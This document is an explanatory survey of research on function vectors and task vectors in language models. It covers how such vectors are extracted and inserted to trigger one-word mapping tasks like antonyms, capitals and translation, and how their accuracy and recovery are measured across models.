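# Function vectors on one-word mapping tasks: antonyms, synonyms, capitals, word translation and parts of speech

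## One-word mapping tasks and how language models learn them from examples

In a one-word mapping task, a language model is given a word or name and must answer with a single word, such as the opposite of "hot" or the capital of France. The prompt contains no instruction, only a few worked pairs, such as "hot → cold, up → down", followed by a new word with its answer missing. The tasks appeal to researchers who study the inner workings of models largely because they are easy, with a rule known in advance and thousands of test items available from a word list. They are also the main test material for work on function vectors, which are single vectors of a model's internal activity that represent a whole task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduced the idea independently.

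### How a model processes a prompt

A good continuation of the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →" is "small". Given this prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. A token may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Short, common words like "hot" and "cold" are usually one token each, while "strawberry" is split into different fragments in different models.

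The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that both groups used, the list is 4,096 numbers long. A series of layers (28 in GPT-J) then revises this vector one after another. Researchers call the vector at one token position, after a given layer, a hidden state. At first, the hidden state at the final arrow contains little more than the identity of the arrow token. After the last layer, it must contain enough information to favour "small" over every other token in the vocabulary, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

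Two kinds of component revise the hidden states. One kind, the attention head, copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At the final arrow, a head compares the hidden state there with those at all earlier positions, gives each position a weight, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. This lets it bring information from "cold" and "down" to the final arrow. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so without them the hidden state at the final arrow could not depend on "hot → cold" at all. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in total.

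A feed-forward layer (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the hidden state at each position without access to the hidden states at other positions. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews studies that probed these layers, or edited them to change what a model states as fact, and finds strong evidence that models store factual knowledge there. An association such as the one between France and Paris would then be stored largely in feed-forward weights.

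Todd and colleagues write the whole step at one position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward layer and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$. Everything here is addition. A layer does not replace the old hidden state but adds to it, and all the terms are vectors of the same length. A researcher can therefore add one more vector of that length to the sum, at any layer, and watch how the prediction changes.

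### Learning from the prompt alone

In the example prompt, "hot → cold" and "up → down" are demonstrations, and "big" is the query. In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations like these without changing the model's weights. The term comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They typically gave it between 10 and 100 demonstrations. The older method, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights, usually on thousands of labelled examples.

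The prompt does not change the model's weights, so anything the model infers about the task must be in its activations while it processes that prompt. It therefore makes sense to look for a representation of the task in the hidden states.

It is less clear whether "learning" is the right word. Two example pairs of opposites don't show that the opposite of "big" is "small", so the model must have learned that in training. The examples can narrow down which continuation is wanted, because "big →" alone could also lead to "large", "grand" (the French) or "adjective". Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Five years later, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms behind in-context learning as largely unknown.

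In the function-vector papers, a zero-shot prompt contains only the query and its formatting, such as "big →". Brown and colleagues had earlier used the term for a prompt with no demonstrations but with a written instruction, for instance to translate English into French. A model that fails on a prompt like "big →" may know the antonym but have no way to tell that an antonym is wanted.

### Five kinds of mapping

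The five kinds of task differ in how inputs and outputs pair up.

| Task | Example | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | France → Paris | nearly one-to-one |
| Antonym | happy → sad | symmetric |
| Synonym | spirited → fiery | one-to-many |
| Translation | bonjour → hello | one-to-many |
| Word to part of speech | tree → noun | many-to-one |

The country-to-capital task has the clearest right answers, because each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country. The exceptions are a few countries with more than one seat of government, such as Bolivia and South Africa.

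If "cold" is the opposite of "hot", then "hot" is the opposite of "cold". Todd and colleagues call such tasks cyclic, and they use this property to rule out one explanation of how a vector could encode a relation, namely as a constant offset between word vectors. Researchers have known for over a decade that simple arithmetic on word vectors captures some relations between words. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". If adding a fixed vector $v$ turned each word into its antonym, then big + $v$ = small and small + $v$ = big. Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2$v$ = big, so $v$ must be zero and "big" and "small" must have the same vector. A constant offset therefore can't produce antonyms, though this argument doesn't rule out one that maps countries to their capitals.

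A word can have several good synonyms or translations. "Big" could give "large" or "huge". The English word "answer" becomes "respuesta" in Spanish if it is a noun and "contestar" if it is a verb, and a prompt that gives only the word does not show which is meant. Antonyms have the same problem to a lesser degree, since both "difficult" and "complex" are opposites of "simple". The labels in the table are approximate.

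In the part-of-speech task, thousands of words share a handful of labels. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the task with GPT-2, a small early model. In its example prompt, "tree" is labelled a noun, "run" a verb and "quick" an adverb, and the model must then label "fluffy" as an adjective. The mapping has no inverse, because the label "noun" does not identify "tree". Some words also fit more than one label. "Run" is also a noun, and "quick" is more often an adjective than an adverb. Because there are so few labels, a model that answered "noun" every time would score well on a list full of nouns, whereas one that answered "Paris" for every country would be right only once. For this reason, when Todd and colleagues searched for the attention heads involved in their tasks, they kept only tasks on which the model, given ten demonstrations,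 scored higher than it would by always giving the most frequent answer.

### Word lists and single tokens

Papers in this area often describe their tasks as single-token, and the phrase covers several different practices.

The antonyms and synonyms that Todd and colleagues used come from *Large-Scale Collection of English Antonym and Synonym Pairs across Word Classes*, for which Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu gathered adjectives, nouns and verbs from the online lexical resources WordNet and Wordnik. Todd and colleagues merged the lists, removed duplicates and kept only pairs in which each word is a single token, which left 2,398 antonym pairs and 2,881 synonym pairs. Where an input had several answers, they prompted GPT-4 with ten examples to choose one and checked its choice by hand. Keeping one answer makes scoring easier but is somewhat unfair to the model. If the stored opposite of "simple"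 is "difficult", for example, "complex" counts as an error. This problem is worse for synonyms, because a word usually has several acceptable ones.

Their translation lists are longer, with 4,705 pairs for English to French, 5,154 for English to German and 5,200 for English to Spanish. They removed cognates, words that look similar in both languages, because a model could do well on them by nearly copying the input. They did not require single-token answers here, and many foreign words take two or more tokens. For those, they scored only the first token. Suppose a model's vocabulary splits "respuesta" into "res" and "puesta". Then "res" counts as correct, even if the model would have gone on to write "restaurante". The same rule applies to capitals longer than one token in the country list, which has 197 pairs that the group generated with ChatGPT.

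Hendel and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting all 18 of their tasks to one-token outputs, which they list as a limitation of their work. The restriction ensures that each score measures what it appears to measure, but it also favours short, common words, which models probably handle best.

Whether a word is a single token also depends on the model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares three families of open models, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, using lists of 60 to 95 pairs per task in which the first token is enough to identify the answer in all three. To build these lists, the researchers had to try every answer with and without a space in front, because "cold" and " cold" can be separate entries in a model's vocabulary. Such careful selection leaves far fewer pairs, and the antonym list of Todd and colleagues is at least 25 times as long as any of these lists.

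*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses a looser rule, counting the model's next token as correct if it begins with the first three letters of the expected answer, ignoring case. If the expected opposite of "big" is "small", "smart" also counts as correct. The paper notes that this rule cannot detect whether the model has capitalised anything in the capitalisation task. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable, even when the task has the same name. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) criticises research on these vectors more broadly for concentrating on single-token outputs and on tasks that are easy to infer from the demonstrations.

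### Answers from the model and answers from the prompt

The prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →" doesn't contain the answer, "small", so the model has to produce it from what it learned in training. Todd and colleagues call such tasks abstractive. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to pick it out. Their examples include choosing the last item of a list, finding the one fruit in a list of animals, and finding the name of a person in a sentence. A vector may produce the right answer on an extractive task just by directing the model to the right spot in the text, which wouldn't work on an abstractive task.

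Antonyms, synonyms, capitals and translations are all abstractive tasks, but much of the work that appears to be about labelling parts of speech concerns a different task. Todd and colleagues have the model pick the verb out of a list of adjectives, or the adjective out of a list of verbs, but they have no task in which it labels a word. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports results on what it calls part-of-speech tagging, but there the model receives a text and must output the first word in it that is a given part of speech, such as a noun or a verb. These tasks are all extractive, so success on them does not show that a vector can make a model label "fluffy" as an adjective.

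The labelling task falls somewhere between the two classes. With ten demonstrations and only a few labels, the word "adjective" will often already be in the prompt as the label of an earlier word, so the model could copy it. But the model must still have learned in training that "fluffy" is an adjective.

### One vector for a whole task

Both groups found that after a model processes a few demonstrations of such a mapping, a single vector captures much of its information about the task. Hendel and colleagues used the hidden state at the last position, and Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of a few attention heads. When they inserted that vector into a zero-shot prompt, the model often performed the same task on a new word.

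A later paper, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), gives a similar example. Adding a vector drawn from prompts like "hot: cold, fast: slow" to the bare prompt "good:" leads the model to answer "bad". Nothing in the vector is specific to "good", and it has to work for "big", "early" and any other word that has an opposite. In GPT-J the vector consists of 4,096 numbers, fewer than there are word pairs in the English–French list alone, which raises the question of how a whole mapping can fit into one vector.

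## How a task vector is extracted, transplanted and scored

The two groups that introduced these vectors posted their preprints on the same day, according to Todd and colleagues' project page, but their procedures are quite different. Hendel and colleagues overwrite a hidden state in the new prompt with their vector, usually called a task vector. Todd and colleagues add their vector, usually called a function vector, to a hidden state. Transplanting either vector means inserting it into a prompt it did not come from.

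### Overwriting a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues start from the idea that in-context learning has two stages. The early layers work out the task from the demonstrations, and the later layers apply it to the query. They write this as

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

where $T([S,x])$ is the model's output for the demonstrations $S$ followed by the query $x$. The task vector $\theta$ is the result of the first stage, $\mathcal{A}$, which depends only on the demonstrations. The second stage, $f$, has access to the query and the task vector but not to the demonstrations.

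Nothing in an ordinary run of the model enforces this split. The hidden state at the final arrow can draw on the query as well as the demonstrations, so a vector taken from it might already contain part of the answer. The later layers can also go back to the demonstrations, in which case a correct answer wouldn't show that the vector was enough. The procedure deals with both problems. In the paper's example, the task is to name the colour of a food:

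1. Run the model on "apple → red, lime → green, plum →". "Plum" is a dummy query, there only so that the prompt has the usual form.
2. Save the hidden state at the final arrow after some layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real query, "corn →", with no demonstrations.
4. At layer $L$, replace the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

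If the model now answers "yellow", the vector cannot simply have contained that answer, because it comes from a run in which corn never appeared. The model also cannot attend to the demonstrations. Overwriting the arrow's hidden state removes everything it held about corn, so attention heads after layer $L$ must retrieve that information again.

A dummy query is an imperfect control because the vector may retain something about plums. The group tried blocking the model's access to the query instead, but this worked poorly. To test how much the dummy query mattered, they made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

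The layer $L$ has to be chosen by trial. If it is too early, the arrow's hidden state presumably does not yet contain enough information about the task, and if it is too late, too few layers remain to apply the task to the query. The group tested different layers on a development set, a batch of items reserved for such choices, and kept the best one, which was at a similar intermediate depth in all their models.

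Across 18 tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, models given a transplanted vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with demonstrations. Without either, they reached only 10–20%.

### Selecting and summing attention heads

Todd and colleagues also began with whole hidden states. They averaged the hidden state at the last position over a set of antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model gave the right antonym for 24.3% of new words. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry task information to the last position.

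They first compute the average output of every head on prompts for a given task:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $t$ is the task, $P_t$ is a set of $|P_t|$ prompts that demonstrate it, and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last position of prompt $p$. The group used 100 prompts per task, each with ten correct demonstrations, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Because the words differ from prompt to prompt, averaging should mostly leave what the prompts share, which is the task and the format.

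Next they make prompts with shuffled labels, in which each input appears with a random output, as in "hot → down, up → cold, big →". The model is less likely to answer "small" here, because the examples follow no rule. The researchers then replace the output of a single head with its average from the correct prompts and see how much this helps. The result is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

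The shuffled prompt is $\tilde{p}$ and the correct answer is $y$. The last term, $f(\tilde{p})[y]$, is the probability the model gives $y$ on the shuffled prompt. The term before it is the same probability after the replacement, written as $:=$. If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "small" from 10% to 15%, the indirect effect is 0.05.

Shuffled prompts make a better comparison than empty ones because they have the same length, format and kinds of word as the correct prompts, but don't pair inputs with their correct outputs. They still show what kind of answer is expected, since the shuffled answers in the capitals task are all capitals. The method may therefore underrate heads that carry only the kind of answer.

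The group averaged the indirect effect of each head over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, and ranked the heads. Even the top head in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by only about five percentage points on average. The function vector combines several:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

In this formula $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top-ranked heads (not the learning stage that Hendel and colleagues write with the same letter). GPT-J's set has ten of its 448 heads, because for most tasks the gains began to level off at around ten. Llama 2 70B's set has 100 of its 5,120 heads. Each model's set is the same for every task, so the antonym and capital vectors differ only because those heads have different average outputs on the two kinds of prompt.

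The researchers add the vector to the hidden state at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). The selected heads are spread over several layers, so adding their summed outputs at one layer puts some of them where they would not normally appear. In a separate test on GPT-J, the researchers instead added each head's average output at its own layer. This worked about as well on most of six tasks, worse on English-to-French translation and better on the past tense.

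### Aggregate results and the choice of test words

The table gives the average accuracy that Todd and colleagues report over six tasks, namely antonyms, capitals, English-to-French translation, capitalisation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
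| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. These models date from 2021 to 2023, and the results matter now mainly as the first demonstration of the effect.

Adding a plain average of hidden states, with no selection of heads, brought GPT-J to only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. This seems hard to square with the success of Hendel and colleagues, who also used whole hidden states. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both methods as one formula, which suggests an explanation:

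$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

The vector $v$ enters at layer $\ell$ with strength $\lambda$, usually 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old hidden state $h_\ell$ remains. A task vector replaces the old state ($\alpha = 0$), while a function vector is added to it ($\alpha = 1$). Adding one whole hidden state to another mixes in a lot of information unrelated to the task, and the later layers may be unable to use the result. Overwriting the old state avoids this problem, and so does adding the output of a few relevant heads. The original studies also used different tasks and prompts, so this may not fully explain the difference.

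The figures in the table cover only test words that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations, so GPT-J's 57.5% is a share of those words, not of the whole list. Without this filter, GPT-J might fail to translate a word because it hadn't learned the French for it, rather than because the vector didn't work. But the filter could also make the method look better by removing hard words. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J tests without it and found essentially the same results, with slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks.

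The test words should also be held out of the prompts used to build the vector, because the vector might otherwise contain some of the answers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* gives an example of this risk in GPT-2 small. With a vector for the capitals task, the model named a capital city for all 120 held-out queries, but almost never the right one, and it favoured capitals from the extraction prompts. A test on the countries in those prompts could have counted some of these answers as correct.

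### Recovery

Saying that a transplant keeps 80–90% of in-context accuracy can be misleading, because the model may do part of the task without any help. A better measure is recovery, the share of the gain from demonstrations that the transplant restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{transplant} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{in-context} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

In Hendel and colleagues' antonym test, GPT-J scored 43% on zero-shot prompts, 78% with demonstrations and 68% with the task vector. Transplanting the vector kept 87% of in-context accuracy (68/78), but it recovered only 71% of the gain from demonstrations (25 of 35 points).

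Todd and colleagues' filter makes in-context accuracy 100% by construction, so recovery is (57.5 − 5.5)/(100 − 5.5), or 55%, for GPT-J and 82% for Llama 2 70B.

Recovery can exceed 100%. LLaMA 7B scored 33% on antonyms with no help, 70% with demonstrations and 74% with the vector, which is a recovery of 111%. Recovery is also unreliable when demonstrations add little to accuracy, because a difference of a few test words can then change the ratio a lot. Demonstrations are more likely to add little when the prompt names the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* uses prompts such as "The opposite of {X} is", which a capable model may complete correctly without demonstrations. The "Q:" and "A:" format used by Todd and colleagues doesn't indicate the task.

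All these scores count only the model's top answer, which can hide an effect. In one example from Todd and colleagues, the English–French vector failed to make GPT-J translate "wolf" as "loup", the correct answer, but it greatly raised the probability of "lou", the start of that word. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) proposes comparing the model's full set of probabilities after a transplant with the set it produces from demonstrations. The paper measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. Smaller gaps went with higher accuracy in its tests, but those tests covered text classification, for example by topic, and not word mappings.

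### Conflicting demonstrations

A zero-shot prompt contains no examples that conflict with the vector. For a harder test, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector of another. In one case, the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense ("go → went"), while the vector came from prompts that turned them into the "-ing" form ("go → going"). The model gave the correct past tense 96% of the time without the vector, and the correct "-ing" form 95% of the time with it.

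The effect was weaker in the other two pairs of tasks. When the demonstrations were for giving the last item of a list and the vector was for giving the first, the model performed the vector's task correctly 78% of the time. It did so 77% of the time when the demonstrations were for giving the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalizing a letter.

This test somewhat favors the vector, because overwriting the arrow's hidden state deletes whatever the model had already gathered there about the past tense. The demonstrations can then affect the answer only through attention heads in later layers. The result suggests that this remaining influence is weak compared with the vector's, but it does not show that the vector would override an intact representation of the past-tense task.

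*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses an ambiguous prompt with three examples of one task followed by two of English-to-French translation. Models tend to continue with translation. The researchers insert a vector for the first task and measure how much the probability of that task's answer rises. They also extract vectors from prompts in other formats, such as French or multiple-choice, to test whether a vector represents the relation itself or depends on the prompt format.

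### Transplants into ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector is tied to the question-and-answer format of the prompts that produced it, first by trying 20 other formats, including "input:" and "output:" labels and a bare arrow. Accuracy on zero-shot prompts averaged 40.0% over the six tasks with the vector and 6.2% without it. Accuracy with the vector was lower than in the original format and varied widely between formats.

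They then placed words in ordinary sentences, such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". They added the vector at the last token and again at each token the model generated. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared among the first five new tokens, which is more lenient than requiring the right word immediately. Across five such sentences, GPT-J produced the listed antonym 46–68% of the time with the antonym vector and at most 2.7% of the time without it.

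One of the sentences begins "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", but with the antonym vector added, GPT-J still completed it with an antonym 52.7% of the time. For example, it completed the sentence about "injure" with "heal". In another sentence, it gave "divorce" as the dictionary definition of "marriage".

Other vectors also worked in running text, though less consistently. The English–French vector succeeded 19–51% of the time, depending on the sentence, and sometimes led the model to continue in French after translating the word. With the capitals vector, the right city appeared within ten tokens 57–72% of the time. The baseline was higher, at up to 23%, because a city name is a natural continuation of a sentence such as "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit".

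### How extraction has changed since 2023

The original methods do not work in every model. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks from the original papers and searching every layer for the best place to insert the vector. Results varied widely, and several model families showed no improvement or performed worse.

Later work has kept the general approach but changed most of the settings. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) sums the average outputs of the top 3% of heads over 50 prompts and adds the result at the middle layer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) selects the heads separately for each task and searches for the best layer. Its results suggest that task vectors and function vectors capture similar representations of a task.

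*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* selects heads without using shuffled prompts. It compares each head's average output on task prompts with an estimate of its usual output at the same token in ordinary text, and selects the ten heads with the largest difference. This takes only one run of the model per prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, this method and Todd's had only two or three of the ten heads in common, and neither was consistently better across six tasks. Using the heads from one method and the vectors from the other often worked best. In GPT-J, the two methods had four to seven heads in common and performed equally well.

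The simplest variant does not use individual heads. *Steerable but Not Decodable* subtracts the average hidden state on zero-shot prompts from the average on prompts with demonstrations. This removes much of what the two kinds of prompt have in common, which a plain average would keep. The method then multiplies the vector by a factor of between 0.5 and 5 before adding it. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points on average over 12 tasks. Vectors also worked well in prompts with different wording, where accuracy on the strongest tasks usually fell by less than ten points. These results are much better than those of Da Silva and colleagues, but the two studies differ in extraction method, prompts and scoring. The reported figures are the best over all layers and factors, so they are probably somewhat too high.

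Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, train the vector rather than extracting it from the model's activity. They object that extracted task vectors are very sensitive to the choice of layer, and that testing heads one at a time ignores how heads interact. They start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it by gradient descent to make the correct answers as probable as possible, keeping the model's weights fixed. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors averaged 83.5% over seven datasets, including antonyms and capitals, compared with 37.8% for extracted task vectors and 37.3% for function vectors. In-context learning scored slightly below 80%.

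This shows how much a single vector can do, but it is weaker evidence about in-context learning. An extracted vector comes from what the model computes when it reads demonstrations, whereas a trained one may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. The regression method of Kwon and colleagues also departs from the original idea, because it computes a different vector for each query instead of representing the task by one fixed vector.

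### Triggering a task and relying on a vector

A successful transplant shows that the vector is sufficient to trigger the task. If the model reliably answers bare prompts like "big →" with antonyms only when the vector is present, the vector must have supplied the missing information about the task, though not the antonyms themselves.

Showing that this vector is sufficient for a task does not show that the model normally relies on it alone. When demonstrations are present, later layers can attend to them directly, and other heads may carry the same information. The small overlap between the two sets of heads in Gemma-2-2B suggests such redundancy, since quite different selections of heads can produce working vectors. To show that a component is necessary, researchers have to remove it from an ordinary run with demonstrations and check whether performance drops.

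Yang and colleagues added trained vectors at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last and still reached 78.4%, while extracted vectors fell below 3% there. A vector can evidently trigger a task from a position where the usual extraction methods don't produce a useful one.

A transplant also doesn't explain how the later layers turn the vector and a query into an answer. Hendel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, along with how the model forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes both as poorly understood.

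## Results for antonyms, capitals, translation, synonyms and parts of speech

Transplants are less reliable on some simple tasks than on others, though later papers often describe them as reliable on simple tasks in general. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, for example, summarises earlier research as showing that adding a function vector robustly triggers various tasks. The table combines two sets of results from 2023, one for LLaMA 13B with the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues and one for GPT-J with the function vectors of Todd and colleagues. A dash means that the group did not test the task.

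| Task | LLaMA 13B, zero-shot | LLaMA 13B, task vector | LLaMA 13B, demonstrations | LLaMA 13B, recovery | GPT-J, function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% | 97% | 83.2% |
| Antonym | 19% | 74% | 80% | 90% | 48.2% |
| English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% | 80% | 44.7% |
| Synonym | – | – | – | – | little effect |
| Word to part of speech | – | – | – | – | – |

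The LLaMA percentages cover every test word, but the GPT-J percentages cover only words that GPT-J answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The GPT-J percentages are therefore already close to the share of ten-demonstration accuracy that the function vector recovers.

The LLaMA tests also seem to have been small. Nearly all the scores Hendel and colleagues report for vectors and demonstrations are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test words per task. At that size, a score near 75% has a standard error of about six points, so the gap between antonyms and translation in LLaMA 13B could be due to chance.

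Both models are old and far weaker than current ones. For newer models, *Steerable but Not Decodable* gives separate figures for antonyms and synonyms.

### Capitals

Transplants work best on capitals. Both groups tested the task on GPT-J, with different country lists and different kinds of vector, and got similar results. Hendel and colleagues' task vector raised accuracy from 19% to 72%. Demonstrations raised it to 80%, so the vector recovered 87% of the gain from demonstrations. Todd and colleagues' function vector gave the right capital for 83.2% of the countries that GPT-J answered correctly with demonstrations.

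In the tests by Hendel and colleagues, larger models were no better at naming capitals with the vector. LLaMA 7B named the right capital 82% of the time with the vector and 80% with demonstrations, while LLaMA 30B scored 72% and 88%. Pythia, a family of open research models, showed a similar pattern: the 2.8-billion-parameter version scored 70% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations, and the 12-billion-parameter version scored 58% and 82%. These differences may be noise, since each test used so few countries.

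Two features of the task probably help. Each country has one accepted answer, so the scoring is fair. Models also produce the capital from the country's name fairly often without the vector (28% of the time in LLaMA 7B), so the vector only has to favour an answer that was already likely. It cannot supply the fact itself, as the wrong capitals from GPT-2 small illustrate.

Function vectors are much less effective when the model must also pick out the last word in a list. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and tested whether it would give the capital of the last country. This time they scored all test items, including those the model got wrong with demonstrations. Accuracy was 32% with ten demonstrations and 15% with a function vector taken from such prompts. The scores were 45% and 16% for translating the last word into French, and 25% and 2%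 for giving its antonym. GPT-J struggled with these tasks even with demonstrations, but its accuracy with the vector was less than half as high on all three.

### Antonyms

Antonym transplants also work well, though the two groups got different results. In the seven models Hendel and colleagues tested, recovery ranged from 71% in GPT-J to 111% in LLaMA 7B, with the other five between 79% and 95%. Todd and colleagues got only 48.2% in GPT-J, even though they filtered the test words.

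Their word list may be part of the reason, because it includes nouns and verbs, whose opposites are often less obvious than that of "hot". The other group used only adjectives. The choice between overwriting and adding could also matter, but the two methods gave similar results on capitals, so that choice would have to affect antonyms much more than capitals.

Without a vector, the seven models still gave the listed antonym 19–43% of the time when prompted with only an adjective and an arrow, but they never turned a verb into its "-ing" form. Antonyms may come easily because opposites often occur close together in ordinary text, as in "hot and cold".

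The effect persists in newer models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tests the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only learned to predict text, and the instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. In the base model, the vector raised antonym accuracy from 46% to 73.8%, compared with 76% with five demonstrations. In the instruct model, it raised accuracy from 56% to 87.0%, compared with 86% with five demonstrations. The vector therefore recovered 93% of the gain from demonstrations in the base model and 103% in the instruct model. These figures are averages over eight prompt wordings, again at the best layer and strength. Zero-shot accuracy is high partly because the prompts name the task.

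### Opposites of words and negation in sentences

Producing the opposite of a word is much simpler than understanding a sentence that contains "not". The reader has to find the negation word and work out its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tests both steps, with antonyms as a point of comparison. The models are GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, and the sentences come from a collection of online reviews. In one task, the model has to output the negation word. In the others, it has to indicate the scope of the negation by copying it out, bracketing it, giving its last word or marking each token with a 0 or a 1.

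With ten demonstrations, both models scored about 65% on antonyms and slightly less on finding the negation word. Their scores on scope varied widely with the answer format. Qwen3-4B scored 76.0% when it had to copy out the scope and 32.6% when it had to give only the last word. Neither model ever answered correctly in zeros and ones, so the researchers dropped that format before testing vectors.

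They then inserted function vectors and task vectors into zero-shot prompts, counting only items that the model had answered correctly with demonstrations. Accuracy at finding the negation word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For identifying its scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, format and kind of vector.

The success on negation words is less impressive than it looks because always answering "not" would score 64.7% on this task, slightly more than either model scored with ten demonstrations (62.0% and 64.3%). A vector that only made "not" more likely could therefore do very well, especially on items the model had already answered correctly.

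The poor results on scope are also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that models may have trouble recognising a task with answers of several tokens, or inferring what scope means from the examples. Answer length cannot fully explain these results, because function vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was a single word. But GPT-J did poorly on that format even with demonstrations. It scored 24.5%, while always giving the last word of the sentence would have scored 56.9%.

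Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope. The researchers think this may be because overwriting a hidden state, unlike adding a vector to it, can remove mistaken results from earlier layers. A good antonym vector is not evidence that the model has an equally usable representation of negation in sentences.

### Translation in two directions

How well a task vector works for translation can depend heavily on which language is translated into which. In Pythia 2.8B, the task vector of Hendel and colleagues raised Spanish-to-English accuracy from 8% to 76%, close to the 82% the model reached with demonstrations. It raised English-to-Spanish accuracy only from 10% to 26%, although the model reached 76% with demonstrations.

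The table gives recovery for both languages, calculated from their results.

| Model | English to Spanish | Spanish to English | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 24% | 92% | 27% | 75% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 59% | 87% | 38% | 87% |
| Pythia 12B | 55% | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| LLaMA 7B | 103% | 66% | 88% | 93% |
| LLaMA 13B | 95% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| LLaMA 30B | 94% | 72% | 92% | 72% |

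Translation into English works better than translation out of English in Pythia, with one exception, but worse in the two larger LLaMA models. The two families differ mostly in translation out of English, where accuracy with a vector was 26–48% in the Pythia models and 70–80% in the LLaMA models. Accuracy into English with a vector was 64–76% in Pythia and 54–76% in LLaMA.

Todd and colleagues tested translation only from English. Besides the 44.7% in GPT-J, they mention low English-to-French accuracy in two larger models, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, although the vector still raised it well above the zero-shot score.

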